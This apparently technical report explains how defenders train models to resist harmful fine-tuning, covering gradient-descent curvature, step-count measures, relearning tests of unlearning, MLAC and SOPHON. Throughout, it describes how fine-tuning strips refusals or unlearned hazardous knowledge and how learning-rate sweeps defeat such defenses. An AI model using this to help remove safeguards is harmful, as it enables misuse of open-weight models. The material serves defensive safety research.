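# How Training Against Fine-Tuning Obstructs Gradient Descent

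## Gradient descent and what resistance to fine-tuning means

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. Businesses fine-tune language models to handle their own documents, and hobbyists fine-tune image generators to draw in a particular style. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's precautions. A chat model that refuses to help with a crime may start helping after brief training on examples of compliance, and an image generator can relearn to draw nudity after its developer erased that ability.

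Several research groups have responded by looking for ways to train a model so that this kind of fine-tuning works poorly. They call this aim immunization, tamper resistance or training-time safety. In this report, the defender is the party that prepares and releases the model, the fine-tuner is the party that trains it afterwards, and the target behavior is whatever the defender does not want fine-tuning to bring out. A defender can try removal, erasing what supports the target behavior in the model, or obstruction, making the behavior slow to relearn whether or not what supports it remains. The two can look the same from outside. Most of the experiments concern hazardous knowledge, refusals and image generation, and how far their results apply to other behaviors is an open question.

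### The gradient step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, written together as θ. Training needs a single number, the loss L(θ), that measures how badly the network does on some data. Language models generally use cross-entropy loss. For each word or word fragment in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next. This is 0 for a fragment predicted with certainty, 0.69 for one given a probability of one half, and 6.9 for one given a probability of one in a thousand. L(θ) is the average over all fragments.

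The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move for a given slope. Fine-tuning repeats this update, anywhere from ten to many thousands of times, on small batches of the fine-tuner's data. In practice, optimizers such as Adam refine the update, mainly by scaling it separately for each weight.

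The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. The second derivatives describe how that slope changes as the weights move, and the Hessian is the matrix that contains all of them. It describes the curvature of the loss in every direction, and this curvature limits the learning rate.

The simplest case has a single weight θ and the loss ½λθ², a bowl with its bottom at zero and curvature λ. The slope at θ is λθ, so one step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.1, the distance from the bottom shrinks by a tenth at each step. If ηλ is 1, a single step reaches the bottom. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step crosses to the other side of the bowl but lands closer to the bottom than it started. If η exceeds 2/λ, each step lands farther up the opposite side, and the loss grows without limit.

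With many weights the bowl has a different curvature in each direction, and since there is only one learning rate, the steepest direction sets the limit for all of them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. The limit is 2/20, or 0.1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges, and a rate of 0.11 converges along the gentle direction while it diverges along the steep one. Even the safe rate has a price, because the error along the gentle direction shrinks by only 9 percent a step and needs about 25 steps to fall tenfold. Now raise the steep curvature to 20,000 and leave the gentle direction alone. The learning rate has to stay under 0.0001, and the same tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. (The ratio of largest to smallest curvature is the condition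 number.)

The limit is less strict for real networks, whose loss surfaces are not simple bowls. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks by plain gradient descent, the largest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η and hover there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. Crossing the limit therefore does not by itself make training fail. The limit also depends on the optimizer. Classic momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the next, raises the largest stable curvature from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the common setting of β = 0.9. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared ten optimizers on one image-classification task and found that, once they rescaled the learning rates to match, the choice of optimizer hardly mattered until training came near the limit. They did not test Adam-type optimizers, which most fine-tuners use,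 so 2/λ is better treated as a guide to the effects of high curvature than as a threshold anyone could compute in advance for a real attack.

### Ways for a step to fail

Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian. To second order, one step changes the loss like this:

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

The middle term is the decrease in loss predicted from the slope alone. The last term corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate η. If the curvature in every direction is positive and at most λ, the loss is certain to fall as long as η is below 2/λ. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a lemma for its own method. A defender who wants the step to fail can target either term, or something the formula leaves out.

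The gradient can be too small for fine-tuning to make much progress. The improvement from a step is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient one-tenth as long yields a hundredth of the improvement at the same learning rate. A plateau is a region where the loss on the target behavior stays high while its gradient is small. A fine-tuner can respond by raising the learning rate, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that flattening alone can work because a flat surface tolerates bigger steps. Adam makes this adjustment almost automatically, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Nguyen and colleagues answer that small gradients should come with high curvature in some directions, which would prevent the bigger steps.

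A gradient of ordinary length can still point in a useless or damaging direction. The training loss may fall because the model learns the format of the fine-tuner's examples but not the capability itself, or training may lead to a poor local minimum, where the loss is still high. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are pessimistic about deliberately building such minima. Theory suggests that they are rare in deep networks, searching for them is computationally intractable, and a little noise in the training lets the fine-tuner escape them. The researchers also dismiss obscuring the gradient with noise, citing earlier work that found such defenses easy to defeat.

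High curvature is another obstacle, because the fine-tuner must use a low learning rate to avoid divergence, and the run then takes far more steps. Rounding adds to the problem, since very small updates to a weight can be lost. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one in a million, so in practice ordinary optimizers can't train on a surface that requires lower rates.

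Finally, a step can succeed on the target behavior but damage the model's other abilities. Let G be the loss on ordinary text. The same step changes G by about −η∇G·g, so if the two gradients point in opposing directions, G rises whenever L falls. The fine-tuner ends up with a model that no longer refuses but also no longer writes coherent sentences. This is called collapse, and unlike the other failures, it can happen while the fine-tuner's loss curve looks normal.

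### Who chooses the learning rate

How much of this hinders a fine-tuner depends on who chooses the learning rate, η. When a developer releases the weights, the fine-tuner chooses the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds the architecture and the loss function to that list. A failed run uses up only computing time, and the fine-tuner can try again with other settings. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe this freedom to modify the model arbitrarily as the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

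The other setting is a fine-tuning service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who uploads data and sees only the resulting model's outputs. The provider holds the weights and runs the training. The typical worry is that the customer's dataset mixes harmful examples with ordinary ones. An obstruction that holds only at moderate learning rates may be enough for a provider who never uses any others, but on released weights it lasts only until somebody tries a learning rate outside that range.

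How well a defense works depends on the intentions of whoever is fine-tuning the model, as well as on their access. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which the defender mainly wants to prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers may know how the defense works. Many defenses that work in the safety regime fail in the security regime.

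### Counting resistance

Resistance is usually measured by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach some score on the target behavior. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this number as the first step t at which the expected loss on the fine-tuner's data is at or below a threshold ε, or infinity if that never happens. The number is meaningful only for a stated optimizer, learning rate and choice of trainable weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where harmfulness never passes the threshold however long training continues, from weak resistance, where passing it takes more steps than the fine-tuner can run. The paper adds that the protected model should keep its ordinary abilities, that the protection should hold against harmful data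 the defender never saw, and that permitted fine-tuning should still work at about the usual speed. It treats this last property, benign trainability, as optional, but warns that people who can't train a model for harmless purposes will be tempted to remove the protection.

For hazardous knowledge, the score is nearly always accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, written by specialists. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help, though one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together into a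 weapon. The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). In that report, four recent open models scored between 78 and 86 percent on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. A model that climbs from 25 to 46 percent during fine-tuning may therefore have learned a test-taking trick and no biology. The researchers cut the set to 868 questions by dropping every one that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

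A step count is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the natural one is the same model without the defense. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, until they scored above 60 percent on WMDP biology. One version had been trained with RMU, an unlearning method released with WMDP that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. That version started at 26 percent, while the undefended model started at 48 percent.

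| Learning rate | Steps to 60%, undefended | Steps to 60%, after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 33 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 23 |

Someone who tested only the lowest rate would report that RMU slows relearning more than fivefold. At ten times that rate, RMU delays relearning by only about ten steps, and some of that delay must come from the lower starting point. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had already recommended sweeping the learning rate from a value too low to teach anything up to one that wrecks the model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still found no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance. When they ran sweeps of this kind on 21 open-weight models, current defenses applied before release largely failed.

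Step counts can mislead in two ways. First, the amount of training in a step varies. In the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, each step covered 16 passages of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or about 33,000 tokens, so they report tokens as well as steps. Other authors count training examples. Second, a run can end because the model collapses. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues stop a run when it reaches the target score or when perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, has doubled, and they count the second outcome as a success for the defender. In their results, "10 steps" can therefore mean that the defense failed at once or that it destroyed the model at once, and a small mark beside the number distinguishes the two.

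The other baseline is training from scratch. A fine-tuner can always discard the weights and train a new model, so making fine-tuning harder than that adds no protection, and most threat models exclude attackers with the resources to do it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) considers a simplified setting in which the fine-tuner trains only a linear classifier on top of the model's features. It defines a model as immunized if the harmful task is harder to learn from those features than from the raw input. For large language models, the full comparison takes a lot of compute. The closest substitute is a model that never saw the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues built several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, by filtering text about biology-related hazards out of the training data. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens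 of fine-tuning on such text. In the literature they surveyed, fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

### Relearning speed as a test of removal

Researchers also use relearning speed to test whether an unlearning method removed knowledge from a model or only stopped the model from expressing it. If the model relearns an answer in far fewer training steps than a model new to the subject would need, it probably still contained something that supported the answer.

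Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked this reasoning on models whose knowledge he controlled. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. He then made a version that had never seen 48 of those people, and another that was trained to stop giving their cities while its lower layers stayed frozen, so that the facts had to remain inside. Ordinary questioning could not tell the two versions apart, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means indistinguishable and 1 means perfectly separable. For the relearning test, he fine-tuned each model on half of the 48 people and measured the improvement on the other half. Because one person's birth city gives no information about another's, any improvement beyond a control run has to come from what the model already held. Relearning scored 0.65 to 0.80 on the same scale.

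The relearning test also works on real unlearning methods. It clearly detected remaining knowledge after RMU, with a score of 0.82 on the larger model, even though a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) found no more trace of the facts than in the model that had never seen them. The result is less certain for NPO, which trains the model to disprefer the old answers. Its scores on the larger model were 0.58 to 0.61, which overlap the range Kaleem treats as no separation when testing by questioning. He also ran the relearning test against only one never-taught model, so it is unknown how much these scores vary by chance.

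Fast relearning is good evidence that some of the knowledge remained in the model. Slow relearning is evidence of removal only if nothing else is slowing the training down. A defender who flattens or steepens the loss can slow relearning without removing any knowledge, so a long relearning time afterwards reveals little about what the weights contain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues demonstrated this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some weights of the unfiltered model in a way that leaves every output the same, and the median time to reach 60 percent accuracy on the training questions rose from 125 updates to 225. The filtered model took 150. Judged by relearning speed, the unfiltered model now appeared to contain less of the knowledge than the filtered one, even though its training data had included the material that was filtered out for the other model.

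Measurements sometimes reveal the obstruction. A model that has lost some knowledge should relearn it about as fast as a model that never had it. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, made that comparison on handwritten digits and found that after 50 steps of relearning, every unlearned model produced the forgotten digit less often than a model retrained without it. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain this slower relearning. Kaleem saw something similar in the outputs before any relearning. His version of GPT-2 that was never taught the facts gave the correct birth city an average log-probability of −9, while the versions unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36. A lack of training on these people would not explain such low values.

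## Self-destructing models: training against a simulated fine-tuner

A defender can obstruct fine-tuning by simulating it while training the model. The simulated fine-tuner tries to teach the model the target behavior, and the defender then adjusts the starting weights so that the next attempt is less successful. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Destructing Models*, which they presented at a workshop and published the following year. They used a tiny model, and the target behavior was guessing a person's gender from a biography. Later researchers applied the same basic design to image generators and large language models.

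### Task blocking

Mitchell and colleagues call their goal task blocking. A blocked model should perform normally on its intended tasks but be so hard to adapt to a specified harmful task that the fine-tuner would rather start from scratch. They assume that the fine-tuner picks the best of a set of procedures, which includes different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). Their baseline is a network with the same architecture but random initial weights.

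One of their two measures is for fine-tuners who have little data. If M is accuracy, or any other score where higher is better, the advantage of starting from weights θ with n training examples is

E_data(θ, n) = M(best result from θ) − M(best result from random weights)

where both results use the same n examples. The researchers average this over several dataset sizes. Suppose that 100 examples bring an ordinary pretrained model to 75 percent accuracy and a random network to 60 percent. The pretrained model has an advantage of 15 points, and successful blocking would reduce it to zero or less.

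When data are plentiful, even a random network may learn the task eventually, and the benefit of a pretrained model is that it gets there sooner. The measure of compute cost therefore fixes a level of performance p and compares the cost C of reaching it:

E_compute(θ, p) = C(random weights, p) − C(θ, p)

C can count training steps, arithmetic operations, hours or hyperparameter trials. Mitchell and colleagues tested only data costs.

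In the original sense, a self-destructing model is as useless for the harmful task as a random network, but no worse. Zero advantage over a random network is a sensible target because a fine-tuner can always start from scratch. Later researchers have also used the name for models designed to collapse under harmful fine-tuning, which is closer to what "self-destructing" suggests.

Instead of starting from random weights, the fine-tuner could also use a similar pretrained model without the protection, if somebody else has released one. Neither measure accounts for this. The defender has to name the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with red teaming, in which a developer plays the attacker to find weaknesses before release.

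### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), reverses a method for making models easy to fine-tune. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced that method, MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task give good results. MAML takes those steps during training, measures the loss at the resulting weights, and changes the starting weights to lower that loss, whereas MLAC changes them to raise it.

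The network in MLAC has two parts. A feature extractor with weights θ turns text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, called a head, turns those numbers into a prediction. There is one head for the desired task and another for the harmful task. A round of training goes like this:

1. In the inner loop, the simulated fine-tuner starts from the current θ and the harmful-task head and takes K gradient steps on harmful-task data. This produces K successive versions of the model.
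2. The defender measures the loss of every version on a separate batch of harmful-task data and averages the results. This average is the outer loss.
3. The defender measures the loss of the original model, before any simulated fine-tuning, on the desired task.
4. In the outer loop, the defender updates the original θ to lower the desired-task loss minus the outer loss, and throws away the fine-tuned versions.
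5. The simulated fine-tuner improves too. Its head and its learning rate get an update that lowers the outer loss, while the desired-task head gets an ordinary training update.

The desired-task loss is included because the defender could otherwise succeed by ruining the whole network. Training the simulated fine-tuner guards against a defense that works only because the simulated learning rate is too low to teach the model anything. It does so only partly, since a real fine-tuner can try dozens of learning rates, while the simulated one has a single learned rate at any moment.

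When the harmful task has only two possible answers, the defender can also drive up the loss by making the model confidently wrong. A model that always gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, but a fine-tuner who reverses its answers gets perfect accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add a step to the simulated fine-tuning, which they call calibration. Before measuring the loss, they find the linear adjustment of the model's two output scores that best fits the correct labels, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. This adjustment can swap the two answers, so the defender gains nothing by flipping the labels. It can also set both scores to zero, which gives each answer a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The calibrated loss therefore never exceeds 0.69, and the defender can reach that maximum only by making the outputs uninformative.

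With no inner steps and no calibration, MLAC reduces to adversarial censoring, which Edwards and Storkey introduced in 2015. Adversarial censoring trains a head to predict the unwanted information from the features, and reverses the gradient where it enters the feature extractor, so that the features become less useful to that head. This protects the features as they are, while MLAC is meant to protect them as they will be after someone fine-tunes the extractor.

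### The gradient through fine-tuning

To update θ, the defender has to know how a change in the starting weights would alter the loss after K steps of fine-tuning. Write α for the inner-loop learning rate, L for the harmful-task loss and θ₀ for the starting weights. With plain gradient descent, each inner step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L(θₖ)

Now shift θₖ by a small amount δ. The gradient there changes by Hₖδ, where Hₖ is the Hessian at θₖ, so the next weights shift by

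δ − αHₖδ = (I − αHₖ)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Each later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind. By the chain rule, the gradient of the final loss with respect to the starting weights is

(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) ⋯ (I − αH_{K−1}) g_K

where g_K is the gradient at the fine-tuned weights. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive this product for MAML, and MLAC needs the same calculation with the opposite sign. Because MLAC averages the losses of all K versions, its gradient is an average of K such products, the shortest with one factor and the longest with K. Using Adam in the inner loop makes the factors more complicated.

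In the simplest case, a quadratic loss with one weight and curvature λ, each factor is the number 1 − αλ. If αλ is 0.1, each inner step multiplies a shift in the weight by 0.9, and 16 steps multiply it by 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185. If the defender moves the starting weight by 1, the fine-tuned weight moves by only about 0.185, because fine-tuning undoes most of the change. The exact gradient is therefore about 0.185 times g_K.

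These factors take a lot of compute to calculate. Software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without writing out the whole matrix, but this takes an additional backward pass through the network, and the defender has to keep the inner loop's calculations in memory. The first-order approximation avoids both by replacing the product of these factors with 1 and applying g_K directly to the original weights. In the example, this makes the gradient 5.4 times too large.

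Lowering the outer loop's learning rate can't correct this error, because its size varies by direction. In the earlier bowl, with curvatures of 20 and 1 and α set to 0.005, 18.5 percent of a shift along the steep direction survives 16 steps, compared with 92 percent along the gentle one. The first-order approximation ignores this difference, so a defender using it puts too much of each update into changes that fine-tuning will erase. Where the loss curves downward, as on a hilltop, fine-tuning magnifies the defender's change. With αλ at −0.1, the change is 4.6 times as large after 16 steps.

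The approximation can even reverse the gradient's sign. If αλ is 2.1, each inner-loop step overshoots the minimum and each factor is −1.1. After an odd number of steps the product is negative, so an update meant to raise the final loss lowers it. This is a problem for a defender who hopes to obstruct fine-tuning with high curvature.

Some information about the slope's rate of change survives because g_K is computed at weights that the inner loop has already moved. For one small inner step on a single loss, the final loss is roughly L(θ) − α‖g‖², where g is the gradient at the start. A defender who raises the final loss therefore raises the current loss and shrinks the gradient. The exact outer gradient is about g − 2αHg and the first-order version is about g − αHg, so the term that flattens the loss is half as large. Nichol and colleagues found the same factor of two for any number of inner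 steps, as long as α times the number of steps is small. In their version, each step uses a different batch of data, and the second term controls how well the gradients from different batches agree. MAML increases this agreement so that learning from one batch helps with the next, and a defender running MAML in reverse would decrease it.

It is uncertain how much omitting the second derivatives matters in practice. Finn and colleagues compared the exact and approximate gradients on a task in which a network had to tell five kinds of image apart after seeing one example of each. Accuracy was 48.7 percent with the exact gradient and 48.1 percent with the approximation, a difference well within the margin of error, and the approximation sped up the network computation by about a third. They suggest that the second derivatives may usually be close to zero because networks of the type they used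 are nearly linear over short distances. That explanation is less reassuring for a defender, who may be trying to create the kind of curvature that the approximation ignores.

The theory is also mixed. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives conditions under which the extra error does not affect convergence, but *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible.

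The first-order approximation would also prevent MLAC from learning the simulated fine-tuner's learning rate. This rate affects the outer loss only through the inner steps, so if the defender treats those steps as constants, there is no gradient for improving it. Similarly, in *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019), a component that weighted the inner-loop loss could not be trained with the approximation. A defender could avoid this problem by treating only the inner gradients as constants and still differentiating with respect to the learning rate. Mitchell and colleagues instead used a software library that differentiates through the inner loop.

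Lengthening the inner loop is difficult even with exact gradients. *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Ji, Yang and Liang, 2020) proved that MAML with several inner steps converges if the inner learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Doubling the steps while halving the learning rate simulates roughly the same amount of fine-tuning, so the guarantee does not extend to ever longer attacks, although the paper allows larger learning rates where the curvature is small. The proof also concerns lowering the loss after fine-tuning, whereas MLAC raises it.

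### Blocking gender identification

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The desired task was to identify the profession. They chose identifying gender as the harmful task, partly because a repressive government might want software that infers personal characteristics from text. A randomly initialized network learned to identify gender from the original biographies with over 90 percent accuracy after seeing only 10 examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. They therefore made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

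The model was BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT, and MLAC training ran for 50,000 outer steps. The researchers then acted as the fine-tuner, using datasets of 20 to 200 biographies. For each attack, they ran 50 trials to search over the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of biographies. They also let the fine-tuner choose hyperparameters using the whole evaluation set, which is a large advantage for a fine-tuner meant to have as few as 20 examples.

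After fine-tuning, the MLAC model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialized network at every dataset size, so it had lost the advantage of pretraining. Its accuracy could still be above 50 percent, because a random network can learn some of the task too. Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, even though it used the same data and also trained the model against an opponent.

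The inner loop seems to explain the difference. Mitchell and colleagues compared MLAC with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps, and 16 were enough to bring the fine-tuned model close to the random network, even though the real attacks could run for up to 1,000 steps. The gap between 16 and 1,000 steps somewhat overstates MLAC's resistance, because a fine-tuner with at most 200 biographies spends most of a long run repeating the same examples. A thousand steps on fresh data would be a harder test. Calibration mattered less than the number of inner steps, improving the blocking only modestly on average.

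Mitchell and colleagues describe the aim as eliminating useful information even after fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show whether MLAC removed the information about gender or obstructed its use, because either could produce accuracy close to the random network's.

On the desired task, the MLAC model did better than a BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, but this was an easy comparison to win because MLAC had trained on professions throughout its 50,000 steps. The researchers did not test whether the blocked model could still learn other permitted tasks, and left this "benign trainability" to future work. The six repetitions show how much the result varies between fine-tuners, but not how much it would vary if the defender ran MLAC again.

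Most of all, a two-way classification task on a very small model is very different from hazardous knowledge in a large language model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, as a baseline for a later method that uses a first-order gradient and a different outer loss. Training diverged when the cross-entropy loss could rise without limit, so they capped it at 11.76, its value when the model gives every word fragment in the vocabulary the same probability. With the cap, fine-tuning attacks raised average accuracy on WMDP questions from 30 to only 34 percent in chemistry, but from 31 to 51 percent in biology. The model defended for biology also scored 49 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 67 percent for the undefended model.

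## Non-fine-tunable learning and losses that fade as suppression succeeds

A defender can keep training from diverging by capping the loss, as Tamirisa and colleagues did when they adapted MLAC to Llama, or by switching to a loss whose gradient shrinks as the suppression takes hold. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed three such shrinking-gradient losses, two for image classifiers and one for image generators, and used them to train against a simulated fine-tuner. They call their goal non-fine-tunable learning. All their experiments used small vision models, and the largest classifier had 53.9 million weights.

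### Beyond non-transferable learning

The goal extends that of non-transferable learning, which *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) introduced as a way to protect commercial models. A vendor might want a classifier that works on the customer's licensed data and fails on everything else. In the basic version, the defender minimizes

L_source(θ) − λL_target(θ)

where L_source is the loss on permitted data, L_target is the loss on data that the model should handle badly, and λ sets the balance. Some versions also push the network's internal features for the two kinds of data apart. This works well on the weights as released. In one test on images of digits, accuracy on a dataset outside the permitted one fell from 97.0 to 14.7 percent, even though the defender had trained only against synthetic substitutes for outside data.

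This objective does not account for what happens after further training. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a non-transferable classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy rose from 10.3 percent, about the level of guessing, to 84.4 percent after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while an unprotected model reached 84.8 percent.

*Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su et al., 2024) points out that a high loss can have two causes. The model may attach the wrong labels to classes that it still separates well, or its features may no longer distinguish the classes. Wrong labels are a weak defense because the fine-tuner can keep the features and relearn only which label belongs to which class.

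Deng and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. Intactness means that the protected model performs about as well as before on its original task. Non-fine-tunability means that fine-tuning it on the restricted task takes at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch. If the fine-tuner does better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model, they count that as a partial success for the fine-tuner.

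### Suppression and reinforcement

SOPHON alternates two kinds of update. The suppression update follows MLAC's inner and outer loops but simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on restricted data, compared with at most 16 in MLAC. The reinforcement update is an ordinary training step on the original task. By default, the defender performs one of each and repeats the pair 800 times. MLAC combined the two aims in a single update, while SOPHON's separate updates let the defender set a learning rate for each and run one more often than the other.

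SOPHON also varies its simulated fine-tuner more than MLAC, which learned a single learning rate for it. SOPHON draws the learning rate at random from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01, and the batch size from five values between 50 and 250. The fine-tuner either starts from the whole model or replaces the final layer with random weights. It always uses Adam and trains every layer. Three GPUs run one simulation each, so each suppression update covers three simulated attacks.

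Fine-tuning at the lowest and highest learning rates probably gives the defender little useful information. Adam tends to move a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 50 steps at the lowest rate shift it by at most about 0.00005, leaving the fine-tuned copy nearly identical to the original model. At the highest rate, the shift could reach 0.5, enough to wreck most pretrained networks even without a defense. Deng and colleagues use the first-order approximation and acknowledge that it may make the algorithm less accurate.

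### Why raising cross-entropy is unstable

A classifier computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each of its C classes. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

ŷᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −log ŷ₁, which equals −z₁ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore large when the model is wrong and small when it is right. That suits ordinary training, in which the steps shrink as the model improves. For a defender who is raising the loss, each success makes the next gradient larger, and the loss has no maximum at which the process could settle. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

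The first replacement for cross-entropy is inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − ŷ₁). Minimizing it lowers the probability of the correct class, as raising the cross-entropy would, but this loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits is ŷ₁ for the correct class and −ŷᵢŷ₁/(1 − ŷ₁) for each other class, so it vanishes as ŷ₁ approaches zero.

The other replacement for classifiers measures how far the output is from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

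−(1/C) Σᵢ log(Cŷᵢ)

Its gradient is ŷᵢ − 1/C, which is zero when every class has the same probability.

Take a classifier with ten classes, and suppose that the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The gradient for the correct class's logit is then:

| Loss | Correct class at 0.9 | At 0.1 (uniform) | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.99 |
| Inverse cross-entropy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
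| KL from uniform | 0.8 | 0 | −0.09 |

As suppression lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient grows about tenfold and the inverse cross-entropy gradient shrinks by a factor of 90. The KL gradient changes sign because 0.01 is below the uniform value, so the loss pushes the probability back up.

The new losses also help when the defender sums the loss over many simulated attacks. Raising the cross-entropy gives the largest logit gradients to attacks that have already failed, while inverse cross-entropy gives them to attacks that are succeeding, where the defender has more to gain.

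Inverse cross-entropy needs labeled data and suppresses one classification, while KL from uniform needs only the images and suppresses every classification of them. Deng and colleagues describe a defender who wants to prevent racial profiling from face photographs. Inverse cross-entropy could block that task and leave gender identification working, but the KL loss would block both.

Image generators need a separate loss. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε added to an image by minimizing the squared error between its prediction ε̂ and ε. The gradient with respect to each component of the prediction is 2(ε̂ − ε), which again grows with the error. The denial-of-service loss replaces the squared error with the squared size of the prediction, ‖ε̂‖². Minimizing this loss teaches the model to predict zero noise on restricted images, and its gradient, 2ε̂, shrinks as the prediction approaches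 zero.

All three losses trained stably. Deng and colleagues used the two classification losses more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

### The fine-tuner's gradient does not fade

These losses make only the defender's gradient fade. The fine-tuner minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, so the first row of the table applies. The logit gradient for the correct class is −0.9 at a uniform output and close to −1, its largest possible magnitude, at a confidently wrong output. The fine-tuner's gradient also stays large for the image generator. If the model predicts zero noise, the gradient at the output is −2ε, or twice the noise.

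If fine-tuning nevertheless stalls, the cause has to lie deeper in the network. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the weights is

Jᵀ(ŷ − y)

where the matrix J records how much each logit changes when each weight changes. A large output error can still produce a tiny weight gradient if J is small, meaning that changes to the weights barely affect the logits.

Gradients from different images can also cancel. Suppose the network computes the same features for every restricted image and gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1. An image from class 3 pushes that class's logit up by 0.9, and an image from any other class pushes it down by 0.1. In a batch with equal numbers from every class, one tenth of the images push up and nine tenths push down, so the average is zero and the final layer does not change, even though every image produces a large gradient there. Ding and colleagues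 aim for this kind of feature collapse directly, with a penalty that pulls the average features of the restricted classes together and spreads out the images within each class.

### Results on small vision models

In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a classifier called CAFormer on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognized classes, and restricted it from learning CIFAR-10. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images between defender and fine-tuner, so neither saw the other's images. The fine-tuner used gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.0001 and trained for 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps.

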